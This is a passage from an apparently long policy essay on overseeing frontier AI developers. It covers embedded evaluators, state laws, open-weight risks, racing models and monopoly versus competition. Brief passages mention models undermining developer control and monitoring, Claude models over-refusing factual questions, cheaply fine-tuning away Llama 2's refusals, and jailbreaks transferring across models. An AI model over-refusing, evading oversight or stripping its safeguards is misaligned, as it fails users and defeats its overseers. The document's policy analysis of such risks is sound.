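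The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one site, traditionally to seven years, to help keep them independent. They can enter the plant without notice. INPO, which the industry founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, draws on the knowledge of people who run other reactors. Its teams spend about two weeks at a plant, and it tells the industry's chief executives how their plants' grades compare.

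INPO had some success with Philadelphia Electric. The NRC shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after operators were found asleep. In 1988 INPO sent the company's board a severe criticism of its managers, and the two top executives soon left. The NRC's order had already made the company's position desperate, so the case doesn't show that peer review would work without a regulator behind it.

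Peer review would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. Most nuclear operators had their own territories in the 1980s, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer visiting from a rival could learn valuable secrets. A monopoly would have no rivals to worry about, but it would also have no peers to review it. Peer review works best with many operators that don't compete, and AI is unlikely to have them.

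### Evidence on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration among AI developers could increase it. One reason is that a few large companies can organise their lobbying easily, while the people affected are numerous and scattered. But competing companies sometimes lobby against each other, and a monopolist has no competitors to oppose it in this way.

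Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) measured the leniency of American bank supervisors. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they were concerned about the local economy and, to some extent, because they lacked resources. The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs in banking.

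Other evidence on how the hope of an industry job affects officials is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers who had led cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had generally been tougher than the others, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

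None of these studies compares industries with different numbers of firms, so they can't show that a merger makes capture worse. The banking study suggests that a state or country that depends on one AI developer for jobs and tax revenue may protect it even if no official wants to work there. Banning officials from taking jobs with developers wouldn't prevent this.

### What outsiders can inspect in late 2026

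AI developers have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who get company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

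Anthropic had looser terms in METR's study of its research, since it could redact any non-public information. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

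The access was still useful because it let METR find things that an outsider with only the public version could not. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the document was less certain and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

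Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic and its reliance on donations count against the charge of closeness, although it does accept free model use from developers. The point about authority is much harder to answer, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't end its examination because it dislikes the examiner.

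In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.
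- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

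Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research long before the public learns about it. However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

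In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is "not comparable". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that some can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

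State laws create some duties that developers can't withdraw. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

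New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold for its main duties. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers must register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

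The revenue thresholds already focus oversight on a few companies without making the market more concentrated, and they spare small developers much of the cost of compliance. But a well-funded startup could train a dangerous model before it had any revenue, and in California it would face only the lighter duties.

### What utility-style powers would add

A law could fill the most obvious gap by requiring developers to record their large training runs, internal uses of AI, test results and incidents in a common format, much like the uniform accounts that utilities keep. A regulator could then read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, without competitors seeing it.

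Hadfield proposes a simple version, in which developers would register each frontier model and confidentially disclose its size and training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. The model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, so the government could halt commercial use by suspending the registration. New York registers developers, so the state knows whom to question but can't use registration to halt an individual model.

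Standing access would let inspectors enter a developer's offices and systems without an invitation. In the United States, a law granting this access would have to respect the constitutional limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court listed only four industries that it had treated as regulated closely enough to allow inspections without a warrant: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. An AI law should therefore give developers a quick way to challenge a demand before a neutral judge, or make inspection a condition of a licence.

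Requiring approval before a large investment, like the certificates that gas pipelines need, would be the most powerful of the three additions and the easiest to misuse. A captured regulator could approve the leader's projects and delay everyone else's, which would create the monopoly that critics of concentration fear.

None of these powers requires a finding that AI is a natural monopoly. Banks compete with each other and still have resident examiners, and a nuclear operator needs a safety licence even if its customers could buy from many other power stations. The finding would matter if the regulator wanted to reject a second developer's data centre as wasteful duplication. Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among the traditional aims of utility law, but a regulator concerned with safety need not pursue it.

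### Open-weight models that anyone can serve

Even perfect oversight of a few frontier developers would miss much of what people do with open-weight models. A developer that serves its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers. Many companies already host open-weight models, and anyone with enough GPUs can run one privately.

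Kimi K3 would take about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of 24 H100s. Renting those costs about $48 an hour, at $2 each. A criminal group could afford that and would have no reason to keep the model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used a single GPU and less than $200 to remove nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

SB 53 imposes duties on companies that train frontier models, but not on hosts that only serve someone else's weights. Regulators could require commercial hosts to report serious misuse and check the identity of customers who want risky capabilities. Hadfield's rule for buyers would also cover models from foreign developers such as Moonshot, because American businesses could not lawfully buy access to an unregistered model. Neither measure would affect someone who runs the weights privately. Cloud companies could check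 who rents their GPUs, but an order for 24 GPUs would attract little notice.

The most important inspection of an open-weight model must therefore happen before its developer publishes it, and evaluators should test it with the safeguards removed. A government can enforce this only on developers within its reach. Inspecting the leading developers at least gives it some warning of what the others may publish later. If open-weight models remain about six months behind, a regulator that finds a dangerous ability in a leader's newest model has roughly that long to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing vulnerable software, before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

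## Whether competition makes developers less careful

Inspectors can check only part of a developer's work, so safety depends heavily on how careful the developer chooses to be. Many AI safety researchers expect competition to make developers less careful, because rivals can get ahead while a developer is testing. If they are right, a market with a single supplier might be safer even if it were no cheaper.

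### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the worry that competition makes developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

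A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

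s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. Adding teams or enmity therefore makes everyone less careful. A team with no rivals would take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
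|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Dropping all precautions is worth half the full range of capability when µ is 2, which makes it very tempting, but only a tenth when µ is 10. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then drop precautions, and a weak team rarely wins a five-team race.

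Knowing more about rivals also tends to raise the risk, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut corners to get ahead.

### Later models of the race

The model assumes that the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* adds luck, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Information about rivals can then make races safer, because some rivals learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. The commercial AI race has not been very decisive so far, since the leading model has usually held its place for only a few months. Developers may still behave as if the race were decisive if they expect AI research to make a lead permanent.

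Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that any developer can cause one, and that the risk depends on the least careful. A developer that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally reckless. With N developers, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0 for one developer, 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five. It falls beyond two because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins when there are more developers. The danger is therefore greatest with two developers if the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

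Polborn later reached nearly the opposite conclusion with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each additional firm shifts the industry towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). In none of these models are two developers safer than one, but the effect of a third differs between them.

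Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the race. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for every lab, no lab could gain on another, and the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25% a month.

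In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs go from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

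In this scenario, a developer cannot make the race safe by slowing down on its own. If one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve.

Competitors might still restrain themselves without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and adjust their speed continuously. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops to let safety research catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms would stop if their rivals did,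 but poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition.

Secrecy reduces the danger in much of Armstrong and colleagues' model and increases it in Fudenberg and Koh's. The second result seems more relevant to AI companies, because they make decisions repeatedly and can react to each other. That result supports giving inspectors access to models that developers use only internally.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people were no more careful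 when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. An exploratory analysis found that they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and that falling behind tended to encourage it. Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show how carefully they would have behaved without one.

### How competition can make AI safer

In these models, developers don't lose customers by being careless, but real customers can leave a supplier whose model leaks their data or deletes their files, and a bank may pay extra for a more reliable model. Competitors also have a reason to look for each other's faults. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety tests of each other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions.

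But customers punish only failures that they notice and that hurt them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms fall on other people, such as the victims of fake intimate images. The customer who makes such an image gets what he wanted, and someone planning a cyberattack would even prefer a less careful supplier.

Competition also limits how much damage a single flaw can do. Vipra and Korinek warn that if one model dominates, products throughout the economy could inherit its errors, or be affected if an attacker tampers with its training data. Suppose each model has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that all of them lose it at once. If four models with unrelated flaws each serve a quarter of the hospitals, there is almost a 4% chance that at least one model fails, but hardly any chance that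 all four do. Hospitals whose systems still work can then take in patients from the others.

The comparison reverses for failures in which one model can harm everyone, for example by helping someone release an engineered virus. A disaster is then almost four times as likely with four equally risky models as with one. More suppliers can therefore protect the economy from outages while increasing the risk of a catastrophe.

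The flaws of competing models are also related, because developers use similar methods and data. Vipra and Korinek mention that attacks researchers developed using Meta's published Llama weights also got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that this similarity can make the race worse. A head start is most valuable if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, which is more likely when the products are similar. But if laboratory tests are poor, each firm may instead wait for the other to release first and reveal the problems.

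A developer without competitors won't necessarily be careful. Suppose a successful release would earn a monopolist $1 billion and give its customers $2 billion in benefits, while a failure would cost society $30 billion. The release is worthwhile for society if the chance of failure is below about 9%. If the monopolist has to pay $10 billion of the damage, it will use the same threshold, as Choi and colleagues' condition for a monopoly implies. If it has to pay only $3 billion, it will accept any chance of failure below 25%.

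Vipra and Korinek see safety risks in both competition and monopoly. Competitors may neglect safety research and move faster than society can prepare. A monopolist may sell less, which limits any harm its product does to others, but it can use its profits to build more powerful models sooner. They therefore want governments to both keep the market open and set high safety standards.

### Nuclear plants, airlines and banks

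Older industries offer some evidence of how competition affects safety. Almost half of the 103 American nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets, mostly around 2000. Hausman's 2014 study compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed with utilities, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. It found no decline in safety after the sales.

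Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that the sold reactors also operated about 10% more efficiently, mainly because they spent less time shut down. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of revenue for every day it is closed, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent faults. But the sales also left three companies with more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity, and some of the improvement may have come from their experience with many plants. The study is good evidence that the profit motive need not erode safety under a strict regulator. It offers little evidence about what happens when companies race each other, because no reactor owner wins the market by generating electricity first.

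Airlines competed much harder after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Alfred Kahn, the economist who led the deregulation, reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20% to 45% lower than before, depending on the measure. Better aircraft and navigation had been reducing accidents for decades, so deregulation doesn't explain the whole decline. The government also kept its safety rules in place.

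Financial trouble seems to have affected airline safety more than competition itself did. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. This suggests that regulators should pay particularly close attention to AI developers that are running out of money. Unlike plane crashes, an AI developer's shortcuts may stay hidden for years.

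Vehicle inspection is a closer match for harms that customers don't suffer, because drivers want their cars to pass and other people breathe the exhaust. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests in New York State and found that inspection stations with more local competitors passed cars at a higher rate.

Studies of banks give mixed results. One theory is that a profitable bank is careful because it has more to lose. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank. A bank worth 50 gains 4 on average by taking it, while a bank worth 100 loses 1. Competition reduces what a bank is worth, so it may encourage gambling. In support of this, Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin found that when American states opened their markets to outside banks, banks that faced more competition took more risk.

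Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, but more likely where regulations restricted competition. A few large banks can still compete fiercely, so the number of firms is a poor measure of competitive pressure.

In banking, as in AI, a failing company can cause far more damage than its owners will pay for. A valuable AI developer would have more to lose from a disaster, but it might also expect the government to rescue it.

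### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of several rival developers soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

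On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They voluntarily promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to reduce some risks but not to slow the race.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested that developers agree on how far their models may surpass people, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

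Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task such as programming without making it better at predicting text.

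Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it would loosen every year. If the computing needed for a given quality halves every eight months, developers could get 2.8 times as much out of the same computing power after a year. A workable limit would need regular revision and probably several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities.

### Why these agreements raise cartel concerns

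Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly are restricting competition, whatever their reasons. Even developers that cared nothing about safety might like such an agreement. If Anthropic halved its research computing from the annual rate of early 2026, it would save about $6 billion a year, and the agreement would protect it from rivals that might otherwise take its customers.

The leader would gain even more. In the earlier example of an innovation worth 20, better inventions arrived at a rate of 0.45 a year. If an agreement cut that rate to 0.2, the same innovation would be worth 40.

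Companies have misused cooperation on safety. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

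Large AI companies have nevertheless called for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. A broad exemption would be hard to justify, because it could shelter agreements on prices or on which customers to serve. Current law already allows some cooperation. As Gan notes, courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test for biological risks would have a good chance under that rule, but a private agreement to postpone better models would be much riskier.

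### Setting a common limit without a merger

A government can avoid most of these problems by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other, and each can send its confidential evidence to the regulator instead of to its competitors. Within the limit, they would still compete on price, reliability and everything else. Gan's scenario draws on a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for outside assessors to estimate the risk from each company's systems and for the government to cap it.

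A ceiling on capability alone would erode the leading companies' advantage, because followers could catch up while the leaders waited, and prices would fall. Some critics of pacing fear that such a rule would protect the leaders, and it could if it also limited the number of licences or charged a high fixed fee. It would then start to resemble a government-enforced cartel. To prevent this, regulators could apply the ceiling equally to everyone and let any developer that meets the safety requirements enter the market.

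If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a modest common rule that delays the most advanced systems by no more than 12 months could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is a much larger reduction than one lab achieves by slowing to the common pace alone, and it doesn't require any labs to merge.

### Whether a regulated monopoly would end the race

A government could instead merge its developers into one regulated company. This would end the race between them, but not the race with developers abroad. Suppose three American labs and one foreign lab are competing. In Gan's scenario, merging the American labs would reduce the number of racers from four to two and the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 53%. A common rule for all four would reduce that chance to 6%. In Polborn's model, the merger could make matters worse, because developers are most reckless when there are two of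 them.

The merged company might also be a more bitter rival. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two national champions with an enmity of 1. A government that had created a national monopoly might well treat it as a strategic weapon, and the rival country would probably notice, which could increase the enmity between them.

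Competitors close behind the monopoly would limit how long it could pause. If it paused for a year, developers six months behind could overtake it, unless they depended on its new models for ideas and training data. Regulated returns might also discourage it from pausing at all, since it would earn more by owning more chips.

Foreign rivals won't necessarily take every risk to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that a country that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is only moderate or the country is not very capable. That finding is less reassuring if the rivalry is intense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Both countries would have to accept a common limit and be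 able to check each other's compliance, however many developers each had.
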